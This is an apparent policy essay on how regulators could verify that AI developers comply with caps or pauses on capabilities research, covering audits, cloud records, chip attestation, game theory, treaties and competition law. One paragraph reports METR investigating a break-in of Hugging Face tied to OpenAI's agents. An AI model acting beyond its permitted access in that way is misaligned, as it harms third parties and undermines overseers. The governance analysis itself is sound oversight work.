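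A sample of that size would be more likely to catch large mistakes than small ones. If a company had put 10% of this compute in the wrong category, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one wrongly labelled project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Repeating the sampling every two weeks would improve the odds, although a reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description.

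Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures through a channel where false reports are punished. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully, but acknowledge that executives could still lie and staff could mislead them.

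### What an error of 6% would mean

Larsen and Dean do not think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to distort a disclosure that has no consequences, but a strong reason to distort one that limits its research. They are especially concerned about compute outside the company and capabilities work classified in the wrong category, partly because a company can misreport both without deliberately lying. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

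Their summary of the estimate doesn't state what the 6% is a percentage of. It could mean 6% of the capabilities compute that a company reports, or 6% of all the company's compute. The table applies both readings to the three imaginary developers, assuming each reports using exactly its 15% allowance. All figures are in millions of chip-hours a year.

| Developer | Reported capabilities research | Possible excess, if 6% of the reported amount | Possible excess, if 6% of all compute |
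|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5.4 | 36 |
| B | 45 | 2.7 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 0.9 | 6 |

On the first reading, the error is small enough for most purposes. On the second, each developer could be doing 40% more capabilities research than it reported, and A's excess would be more than twice C's whole allowance. Even so, A would have cut its research from 384 million chip-hours to at most 126 million, a reduction of about two-thirds. An audit with that much error could confirm that developers had slowed down substantially, but not whether A had gone slightly over its limit. The estimate is also only a forecast.

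A regulator could choose rules that take less judgement to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use part of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. An auditor would then mostly check that a company had published its work, and would not have to decide whether the work was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would avoid using their best models and methods in work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would start with about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if it all went to capabilities, and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the rule worked.

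### Cloud records and chips

An AI developer that rents chips leaves records with its cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers could check on developers for governments, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers already collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and could probably use these to tell whether a job was a large training run and how much compute it used. They would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

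This route needs the least new technology. It mainly needs a legal duty to keep and report the records. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had started to create such a duty for records on foreign customers.

Another approach is to build the check into the chips. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes hardware that uses cryptography to attest to how it has been used without disclosing the details of the training. This would help most between governments that do not trust each other, but each would still have to trust the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to avoid this problem. It taps the network between machines and repeats some of the calculations to see if the results match, so neither side has to trust a digital component supplied by the other.

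Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey from early December by David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who says he is not an expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again under supervision. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises similar doubts about current prototypes for confirming that chips are only running existing models.

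Even a working device would produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* observes that excusing every anomaly as a fault would do little to deter cheating, while treating every fault as cheating would make the agreement collapse. It recommends testing the system beforehand for typical false alarms and agreeing on how to escalate an investigation until it identifies either a fault or a violation. Developers under a domestic law would need the same protection. A company with older or more varied equipment might have more faults, and counting those faults as evidence of dishonesty would be unfair.

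### Evaluators and inspectors

People inside a company can examine things that meters cannot measure. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers give independent evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access to their internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first of three steps. A company can take it without making an agreement with its rivals, which is an advantage because the law firm warns that competitors who coordinate a slowdown could face antitrust claims. Embedded evaluators would have more continuous access than an auditor who visits once a year, and the White House accord does not require companies to give that access to the external auditors they must hire.

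METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates how much work a check can involve. OpenAI's agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read this material, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR could not be sure that the AI had described the agents' behaviour correctly. It also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text it could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

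The money is trivial for a leading developer. The dependence is more worrying, because the company under investigation controlled how fast the investigators could work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to chips can do the research needed to hold the laboratories accountable. A public body with its own computing budget would be more independent, and could also use that budget to check small developers that can't afford to host evaluators.

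Inspections between countries raise the same problems, and the parties trust each other less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training runs by tracking chips and verifying their use.

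AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors could question staff and examine hardware, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. War on the Rocks describes a less encouraging precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

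Optimists and sceptics are partly discussing different tasks. Inspectors could probably notice a very large training run in a data centre they could freely enter. Confirming that a busy data centre is doing only permitted work, without revealing its owner's secrets, is much harder. A domestic regulator has an easier job than a foreign inspector because it can compel companies to hand over records and punish them for lying, so it has less reason to wait for better chips.

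### California's first year

California's SB 53 is the most developed American example of checking what AI companies say about safety. Soon after it passed, the advocacy group ARI complained that it lacked any systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

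A year later, a team from the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions reviewed SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies power to verify the claims. They call it a critical first step, but conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

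They also still treat some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. We can therefore learn more from the first year about what the state has yet to build than about which developers kept their promises. ARI's criticism has held up reasonably well, although a law meant to produce evidence for later rules needs more than a year to do so.

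The level of detail in the frameworks also affects how evenly the law applies to developers. Suppose developer A promises to run 100 specified tests before each release, and developer B promises to run "appropriate" tests. If both run 80, an official can show that A broke its promise but would struggle to show that B did. A common minimum level of detail would protect companies that write clear commitments from this disadvantage.

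### Why some developers are easier to check

If developer B rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of B's use and can report it without B's help. If developer A owns its data centres, A is both the provider and the customer. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply compute to themselves, so that A could not avoid them by calling its use internal. Both developers would then face the same legal duties, but the evidence about B would still be better because it comes from a separate company. The difference shrinks when a provider has an exclusive partnership with the developer it is supposed to monitor.

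Foreign developers are usually harder to check than domestic ones. Under its rule of 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department can reach some of them through the data centres they rent from. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the rule requires a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. If a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, officials treat it as potentially in violation.

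ChinaTalk estimates that remote access accounts for about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The rule largely doesn't apply to the remaining chips, and it doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent inside the United States. ChinaTalk is also unsure whether the department will enforce it. But the rented compute may be fairly easy to find. The research group Epoch tracks overseas capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of that capacity is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

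Training is easier to watch than inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks). A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and reading them could invade users' privacy. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order don't count inference. Yet a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it does more work on each question, and its developer might have none of the legal duties that the larger model's developer would have.

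Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen use technology that large companies already use commercially, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

### Who pays for the doubt

When some developers' compliance is harder to verify, the burden can shift onto those whose compliance is easier to verify. Suppose a regulator wants to keep total capabilities research at or below 150 million chip-hours, and allows developer A 90 million, B 45 million and C 15 million. A and C open their records, which show that they are using exactly their allowances. B's records are poor, and officials can establish only that it is using between 45 million and 65 million. To be certain of staying within the total,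 the regulator has to cut 20 million chip-hours. If it cannot force B to cut back, it may reduce A's allowance by 22%, to 70 million, because of doubts about B's use.

Regulators may cause a similar shift without intending to. If officials inspect the companies whose records they can easily obtain, they will find more violations there, even if other companies break the rules just as often. If legislators write duties around what officials can measure, most of the duties will fall on developers that do large, recognisable training runs. Openness also carries a risk, because checks that provide more assurance can expose more valuable information, as War on the Rocks argues.

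Developers would then have a reason to be less open. Developer A might write vaguer promises or refuse to host evaluators if cooperating only reduced its allowance. The regulator could reverse this incentive by counting every chip-hour as capabilities research until the developer showed otherwise. If Developer B had 300 million chip-hours and could account for only 280 million, the other 20 million would count against B's allowance, and A would keep its 90 million.

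This would be fair to a company that chose to keep poor records. It would be harsher on C, which might be honest but unable to afford the necessary software and staff, so the regulator should help small developers keep records before presuming the worst about them. The approach also depends on the regulator having authority over the developer. If B operated only from its own data centres abroad, the regulator could count the missing 20 million chip-hours against B but could not make B give them up.

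## What can be asked of a developer that cannot tell whether others comply?

Audits and records reduce a developer's doubts about whether its rivals are complying, but rarely remove them. A regulator can still require the developer to test its models and protect their weights, because developers owe the public those precautions whatever their rivals do. Doubt is a better excuse when developers are asked to hold back together, as in a pause or a cap on research, because one that holds back alone may sacrifice a lot and achieve little. The excuse is stronger the less likely the others are to comply and the more the developer would lose if they didn't.

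### Hobbes and Rawls on going first

Thomas Hobbes described this problem in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that when people make an agreement with no government over them, whoever performs first has no assurance that the others will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed. Any reasonable suspicion that the others won't perform therefore makes the agreement void. If a common power can force everyone to perform, that suspicion is no longer reasonable, and whoever is due to go first must do so.

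Hobbes adds that the suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement, such as a new fact or a sign that the other party doesn't intend to perform. He reasons that people should not be excused from a promise by a fear they were willing to promise despite. The companies that signed the White House accord knew in September 2026 that their rivals might cut corners. Under Hobbes's rule, none of them can now cite that general worry as an excuse, though one could cite a rival's failure to hire an auditor by the agreed date.

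Hobbes's excuse for the party that must act first also depends on what that party stands to lose. He thinks nobody can give up the right to defend their own life, and someone who disarms alone may be killed. A developer that pauses alone usually loses customers, so the argument applies less well to it than to a government that fears a hostile state will build a dangerous weapon first.

Manolatos explains in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy* (2018) that John Rawls separated two problems Hobbes had treated as one. In the isolation problem, people decide separately and each chooses rationally given what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. In the assurance problem, each person is willing to contribute only if the others do. Rawls thought that people who suspected others of not contributing could stop contributing themselves, especially when it was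 risky to be the only one following the rules. His solution was a society in which people regard acting justly as part of their own good and know that everyone else does too. AI developers do not know this about one another.

### The assurance game

*Assuring Cooperation* (2010) observes that game theorists usually treat providing public goods as a prisoner's dilemma. It also uses stories from Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau to discuss assurance games. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare. Each would rather share the deer, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

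Suppose developers A and B have agreed to pause, but neither can see whether the other has paused. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

| | B complies | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A breaks the rule | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If p is the probability that B complies, A can expect 3p from complying and 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p from breaking the rule. Complying is at least as good for A when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means A must think B is at least 50% likely to comply.

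That bar moves with the cost of complying alone. If A's payoff in that case is s, complying pays when

p ≥ (1 − s) / (2 − s).

If complying alone would be a disaster for A, with a payoff of −2, the confidence A needs that B will comply rises to 3/4. If A and B pause in short stages, so that A can stop soon after B cheats, A's payoff from complying alone might rise to 0.5, and the confidence it needs falls to 1/3. A developer that is 60% confident its rival will comply should therefore comply in the original game and in the staged one, but not when complying alone would be disastrous.

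B reasons the same way about A. If each thinks the other is only 40% likely to comply, both will break the rule and get 1, although both wanted to comply and could have had 3. Neither is greedy or dishonest. They could have avoided this just by learning that the other also wanted to comply.

More rivals make the problem harder. If A gains from the pause only when four rivals all comply, and each is independently 80% likely to do so, the chance that all four comply is 0.8^4, or 41%. For that chance to reach 50%, A would have to think each rival about 84% likely to comply. This is a reason to be wary of a promise that depends on every competitor being careful, such as one Anthropic has made.

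### When trust is not enough

If the payoff for breaking the rule while the other developer complies rises from 2 to 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A still expects 3p from complying, but now expects 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from breaking the rule. Breaking the rule is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, even if A is certain that B will comply.

A penalty can solve this problem, but information about B can't. The gain from cheating is always 1, so an expected penalty of at least 1 cancels it. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the penalty for each one caught has to be at least 4.

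Smaller penalties are useful in the assurance game, where an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers how confident A must be that B will comply, from 50% to 25%, for complying to be worthwhile. Hobbes's common power thus deters those who want to cheat and reassures those who don't. But if B complies while facing a large fine, A learns little about what B would do if enforcement lapsed.

An assurance game can also turn into a prisoner's dilemma if the developers care about their ranking. Suppose each subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own. When both comply, A's score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If A cheats while B complies, A's score is 2 − 0 = 2, so it prefers to cheat. In this example, A has that preference whenever it subtracts more than a third of B's payoff. Manolatos makes a related point about Rawls, arguing that envy threatens a just society separately from the lack of assurance, because people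 also care how they compare with others. Although companies do not feel envy, their investors and recruits care a lot about which one is ahead.

It is hard to know which game real developers are playing. A shared testing standard is probably closer to an assurance game, because skipping tests saves little money and an accident could damage the whole industry. A research cap looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a secret breach could give a developer a lasting lead. Developers' statements don't settle the question. Even in the assurance game, a developer that plans to break the rule gets 2 if its rival complies and only 1 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise to comply. When a rule limits research, regulators should plan for a prisoner's dilemma, because penalties also work in an assurance game, while relying on trust fails in a prisoner's dilemma.

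### Must people be able to check a duty of justice?

The game shows when complying serves a developer's interests, but not whether justice can require something that nobody can check. Philosophers have debated that question in connection with pay.

Rawls applied his principles of justice to a society's main institutions. G. A. Cohen thought they should also guide people's choices at work, so that a talented surgeon should not hold out for a high salary if she would do the job for less. Andrew Williams objected in 1998 that a duty of justice has to be public, meaning that people must be able to know that it applies to everyone, what it requires of them and how far others comply. Cohen's proposal seems to fail this test, because the surgeon's neighbours could not judge her without knowing how much she enjoys her work, what else she could do and how much concern for herself is reasonable.

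Under Williams's requirement, a developer could have a duty to run 100 specified safety tests, but not a duty to give safety "due weight" in every decision. A cap on capabilities research falls somewhere in between.

Cohen replied with the example of Britain in the Second World War, when people felt bound to do their bit although nobody could say exactly how much that was. Housework is another example, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a couple shares it fairly, but one partner can still treat the other unjustly. *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* (2021) raises several problems for Williams's requirement and argues that his opponents could reformulate an egalitarian ethos to meet it. For instance, people could replace a duty to take no more pay than they need with a duty to take no more than twice the average wage, which is cruder but much easier to check. Regulators make the same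 trade-off when they replace a duty to do enough safety research with a duty to publish the results of a fixed share of it.

In *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), Andrew Lister partly defends Williams's side. He argues that some duties of justice apply only if others reciprocate, and that reciprocity is part of justice between people as well as a way of keeping institutions stable. But he does not think every duty depends on reciprocity, because people also owe some duties to third parties.

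Lister's distinction is useful for developers. A duty to join a pause is partly owed to the other developers that pause, so doubt about whether they are complying can weaken the duty. Safety tests are different because a developer owes them to third parties its models could harm. Williams's test is therefore most plausible for duties of mutual restraint. It is also a good guide for writing penalties, because even if an uncheckable duty binds a conscientious developer, it is unfair to fine a company for failing to do something that nobody could have specified.

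### Four defaults

A regulator has to tell developer A what to do even when the evidence about whether developer B is complying is inconclusive. Suppose A and B have agreed to wait 12 weeks before using their new models in research. Four of the weeks are for safety tests that each developer would owe the public whatever the other did, and the other eight are a mutual slowdown. B will either wait the full 12 weeks or not wait at all.

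| Default | A waits | If B is cheating | If B is complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume compliance | 12 weeks | A loses 12 weeks to B | No error |
| Presume violation | 0 weeks | The public loses A's safety tests | B loses 12 weeks to A, and the public loses the tests and the slowdown |
| Absolute minimum | 4 weeks | A loses 4 weeks to B | B loses 8 weeks to A, and the public loses the slowdown |
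| Scale to confidence (here 50%) | 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 weeks | A loses 8 weeks to B | B loses 4 weeks to A, and the public loses half the slowdown |

If an honest developer wrongly presumes that its rivals are complying, it bears all the harm of the mistake, whereas wrongly presuming violation harms the public and any rival that did wait. Presuming violation is also likely to cause it, because a rival has no reason to wait once it knows that the developer won't. Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise a related problem for moral theories that take people as they are, which is that assuming people will never behave better than they do now may already concede too much.

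An absolute minimum is the easiest default to enforce, since nobody has to estimate anything about B. But it gives up the slowdown even when the developers could have trusted each other.

Scaling A's duty to its confidence in B can lead both developers to do less and less. Suppose each starts by waiting 12 weeks, made up of four weeks of tests and an eight-week slowdown. Each then always waits 90% as long as the other did last time, because it is never quite sure of what it saw. The wait falls to 10.8 weeks, then 9.7, and after seven rounds it is less than half the original. If the developers always do the four weeks of tests and apply the 90% only to the slowdown, the slowdown still shrinks, but the wait can never fall below four weeks. The wait stays longer if completing the tests also counts towards trust. If each developer waits 4 + 8 × 0.9 × x/12 weeks, where x is how many weeks the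 other waited last time, the wait settles at 10 weeks, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.

The best default is therefore probably a fixed minimum duty to the public, plus a further duty that depends on how confident the regulator is that the developer's rivals are complying. The regulator should make that judgment because A could shorten its own wait by exaggerating its doubts. If B refuses to let anyone inspect its records, that should count against B.

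Even a careful judgement can be wrong. Kugelberg and Stemplowska use Derek Parfit's distinction between evidence-relative duties, which depend on what someone has reason to believe, and fact-relative duties, which depend on what is true. If strong evidence indicated that B was cheating and A stopped doing its part in the slowdown, A complied with its evidence-relative duty even if B turns out to have been honest. A regulator can fairly blame A only for ignoring evidence it had or could easily have obtained. Evidence of the second kind has to count because A would otherwise have an incentive not to ask whether B was complying.

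### What a failed audit proves

An audit that catches nearly every cheat can still be poor evidence against any particular developer it flags. Suppose 10% of developers cheat, and an audit flags 95% of those that cheat and 10% of those that are honest. Then 1,000 audits would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |
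| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 185 flagged developers, or about 51%, are cheating. Honest developers are so much more common that a small error rate produces nearly as many false alarms as correct flags. A pass is much more informative, because only five of the 815 developers that passed are cheating. It raises the chance that a developer is honest from 90% to 99.4%.

In the original assurance game, a flag on B would lower A's confidence that B is honest from 90% to just under 49%. A needs 50% to justify complying, so it would do slightly better by breaking the rule. But there is almost an even chance that the flag is a false alarm. If it is, and B notices A breaking the rule, B may stop complying too, which would end the agreement.

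Such accidents would be common. If A and B are both honest and each is audited once a year, the chance of at least one false flag within five years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An agreement that released everyone after a single flag would probably end within that time.

A second audit helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those of the first. It would again flag about 90 of the 95 cheats, but only nine of the 90 honest developers. A developer flagged twice is therefore about 91% likely to be cheating. If two flags were required, the chance of a false alarm between A and B within five years would fall to just under 10%. But the second flag adds little if both auditors rely on the same faulty logs or use the same AI system to read them.

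These results also depend heavily on how common cheating is. About 9% of flagged developers would be cheats if 1% of all developers cheated, compared with 90% if half did. Auditors have to judge the rate from developers' incentives and past conduct, because the frontier has too few companies to measure it by counting. They should say what rate they assumed.

After one flag on B, A may reasonably ask for a second audit and postpone any step it has not yet taken. The regulator may order B to preserve its records and let investigators in. These measures don't do much harm if B is honest. A single flag doesn't justify A permanently dropping its part of the slowdown, and no number of flags would justify dropping its safety tests.

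An honest developer harmed by a false alarm may deserve a remedy even if everyone behaved properly. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss an innocent person whom a well-run justice system imprisons by mistake. She arguably has no complaint against the officials, who met their obligations. But they imprisoned her deliberately, unlike a boulder that traps someone in a cave, so they may have a duty to make up for it. Similarly, if a regulator stops B's research for a month because of a false flag, it could make up for the lost month by extending the next pause for B's rivals or letting B use more compute later.

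### Conditional promises and small steps

A conditional commitment removes the risk of complying alone, because A's promise to pause binds it only when B is bound too. The Paris climate agreement worked this way, taking effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. Suppose a pause took effect once developers with 80% of all frontier compute had signed. If the three developers held 60%, 30% and 10%, A and B could trigger it by signing. Neither would risk anything by signing first, but C could stay out and benefit from their restraint.

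A condition that rivals sign an agreement is easy to check, because anyone can see who has signed, but conditions about how rivals behave are much harder to check. Some of Anthropic's promises apply only once there is good evidence about competitors. When it is unclear whether rivals are complying, it would be better for a promise to apply unless an independent body finds that one of them has broken the agreement.

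Lifland draws a related distinction between unconditional and conditional pacing. An unconditional rule might cap research at 10% of compute at all times, while a conditional one might slow a company down only when a risk assessment goes badly. Under the conditional rule, one company could slow down while another carried on, or the same company could slow down one week and speed up the next. Conditional pacing may be sensible for safety, but it makes cheating harder to recognise. If company B is working at full speed, company A can't tell whether B has broken the rule or just passed its assessment.

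Taking small steps reduces how much a developer can lose. A and B could each wait two weeks at a time, rather than promise to wait 12 weeks, and continue only if the other had also waited. If A caught B cheating at the first check, A would lose about two weeks. The early steps also provide evidence of whether B is honest. Suppose A is 40% confident that B is honest, and thinks an honest rival would certainly complete the first step while a cheat would do so half the time to appear honest. If B completes it, A's confidence rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%, which is enough for A to continue in the original game.

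A developer that plans to cheat could complete all the easy steps and break the agreement at the last one. Steps therefore work best when they are similar in size and the developers expect to keep dealing with each other.

A step must also require a developer to give up something it wants. Lifland warns that pausing only training creates a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding improvements and store them up. When training resumes, progress could come in a burst, and other companies or countries might have stolen the improvements by then. B could then appear to have paused for three months while losing very little. A pause that also slowed research would be better evidence of restraint, but it would be harder to verify.

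### Disclosure and a neutral judge

A developer's promise to comply is persuasive only if making it would cost a cheat more than an honest developer, because both want their rivals to believe them. An advertisement about safety costs both the same. Letting inspectors read every job log costs a cheat much more, since it might be caught. For example, if access costs $5 million in staff time and a cheat would also face a 60% chance of a $100 million penalty, inspection would cost an honest developer $5 million and a cheat $65 million on average. A developer that accepts inspection therefore gives its rivals some reason to trust it.

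The disclosure must cover everything relevant, however, or a developer that is cheating can safely disclose only the parts that contain no evidence of it. Lifland describes how an auditor would confirm that a company is not yet using a new model internally. The auditor has to separate internal jobs from those that serve customers and check that no internal job runs the model. The auditor also has to check that the company is not sending research tasks to the model through its public service and bringing the results back in, or using another company's model for the same research. Learning how to audit even a simple rule like this may take months.

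Hobbes writes that people in a state without government are "judges of the justness of their own fears". With a neutral body, someone other than A would judge whether A's fears were justified. The body could inspect both developers' confidential records and announce only whether either had exceeded its limit, so neither would learn the other's secrets. Even without the power to punish, it would help honest developers in an assurance game, because each would know that the other had heard the same finding. In a prisoner's dilemma, its findings would not be enough unless someone acted on them.

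### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used several of these devices. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, and it banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, then destroyed them in stages over three years. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country could station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

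The treaty worked much less well when doubts about compliance arose after its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and complained in turn about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. The treaty's commission for such disputes consisted only of the two parties, so nobody neutral could examine the secret evidence and decide. The United States gave notice in February 2019, left the treaty in August and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile less than three weeks later.

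The early inspections succeeded in large part because compliance was easy to observe. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them, whereas a compute regulator would have to judge what researchers are doing with chips they are allowed to own. Longer inspections might not have prevented the later dispute, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and a country could test a new missile elsewhere. But the lack of a neutral judge clearly made the dispute harder to settle. The only formal remedy was to leave the treaty, so the United States had to choose between keeping all the limits and ending them for everybody.

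### A right to relief

An older treaty had a more flexible remedy. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleships above 35,000 tons, after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. If a country outside the treaty exceeded the limit, a member could too, but only as far as its security required and after consulting the others. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger ships. Japan refused to say, and in June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact already building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

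The three governments treated Japan's silence as evidence, which was reasonable because Japan could easily have given an honest answer. They also kept a limit. War began the following year and ended the treaty, so its record is too short to show whether such a remedy would last.

A compute agreement could give developers a similar right. If A had evidence that B was cheating, A could apply for relief to the regulator, which would have, say, 30 days to order a second audit and decide. If the regulator agreed with A, it could shorten the eight weeks of A's pause meant for mutual restraint, while leaving the four weeks of safety tests in place. The relief would end once B passed an audit.

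The three navies could build larger battleships mainly at their own taxpayers' expense, but a developer that shortens its pause may also increase the danger to people outside the agreement. The regulator should therefore first consider relief that doesn't speed anyone up, such as delaying B's next release or making B pay for the business A lost. If the regulator has no authority over B, a shorter pause may be the only relief it can offer A, and it should then ask whether the public could reasonably accept the extra danger.

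## Is it fair to penalise one violator while others escape?

Suppose a regulator catches developer A skipping a required safety test, and A can show that developers B and C skipped theirs too but haven't been charged. It can still be fair to penalise A alone, because A broke the rule whether or not its rivals are charged. But if the regulator could have charged all three, it needs a good reason for charging only A.

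### Asking to wait for competitors

In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered two companies to stop illegally charging some customers more than others. Moog Industries asked a court to postpone its order, because it would lose a lot of money if it gave up pricing practices that its competitors could still use. C. E. Niehoff & Co. told the FTC that the order would force it to close. One court of appeals refused Moog's request, while another postponed Niehoff's order until a date the court would choose.

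The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FTC in both cases in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. FTC* (1958). The justices thought the FTC was better placed than a court to judge whether a practice was common across an industry, whether a delay would harm competition, and how to use its limited staff. A court could overrule the FTC only for a "patent abuse of discretion".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967) concerned a maker of plumbing fixtures that gave about 10% off to customers who bought a truckload. Some customers could not afford a truckload and competed with others who got the discount, so the FTC ordered the company to stop. A month later Universal-Rundle asked the FTC to suspend the order and investigate the whole industry, though it had not mentioned its competitors in the four years the case had been open. It offered evidence that its competitors'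 discounts averaged 18%. It also had less than 6% of the market and had lost money three years running, while its five largest competitors had reported profits. A court of appeals agreed that the order would sacrifice one of the industry's smallest companies for the benefit of its giants.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Truckload discounts were illegal only if they harmed competition among customers, and Universal-Rundle had not shown that its competitors' discounts did so. Even if it had proved that its competitors were breaking the law in the same way and that the order might cause it serious losses, the FTC would not necessarily have had to delay the order. But the justices added that the FTC had no "unbridled power" to bring proceedings that would "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators", without explaining what would count as arbitrary. Presumably a company would also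 have to show that the agency had no sensible reason for acting against it first.

Developer A would face similar difficulties. It could not rely on B having run fewer tests, because B's model might be less capable and need fewer. A regulator should also be more willing to postpone some duties than others. Delaying A's registration fee until B has to pay one too does the public little harm, but delaying A's safety tests leaves people in danger from A's model.

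### Unlawful favours and unequal fines

Under EU law, nobody may rely on an unlawful act that favoured somebody else. The European Court of Justice stated this principle in *Williams v Court of Auditors* (1985), a staff dispute, and has repeated it since. It took a similar approach to competitors in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), a case about wood pulp. The European Commission had accused 43 producers and trade associations of fixing prices, and fined 36 of them. The judges rejected most of the Commission's case for lack of proof. But they held that a company that did break the law could not escape a penalty altogether on the ground that another company had not been fined, when the other company's circumstances were not before the court.

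A gambling tax dispute shows the difference between an unfair rule and a mistake in applying one. British officials charged Rank, a casino and bingo company, value added tax (VAT) on some slot machines but in practice exempted similar ones. According to VATupdate, a tax news site, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a law may not tax similar games differently, even if nobody proves that they compete. But a company cannot get its tax back just because officials wrongly exempted similar services that the law did tax. By the same reasoning, A should be able to challenge an arbitrary exemption written into an AI law, but should not be able to claim an exemption just because an official mistakenly gave one to another developer.

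Comparisons matter more when judges set the size of a fine. In 2007 the Commission fined Guardian €148 million for fixing glass prices with three other companies. It calculated the fines from sales but left out sales within the same corporate group. Guardian was the only one of the four not vertically integrated, so this method favoured its rivals. In the European Court of Justice's *Guardian Industries and Guardian Europe v Commission* (2014), the company asked for a 37% reduction, because internal sales made up 37% of the market. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the Commission thought any error affected only the other companies' fines. The judges nevertheless cut Guardian's fine by 30%, to €103.6 million, as the European Ombudsman's *The Court of Justice reduces the fine imposed on Guardian* (2014) explains.

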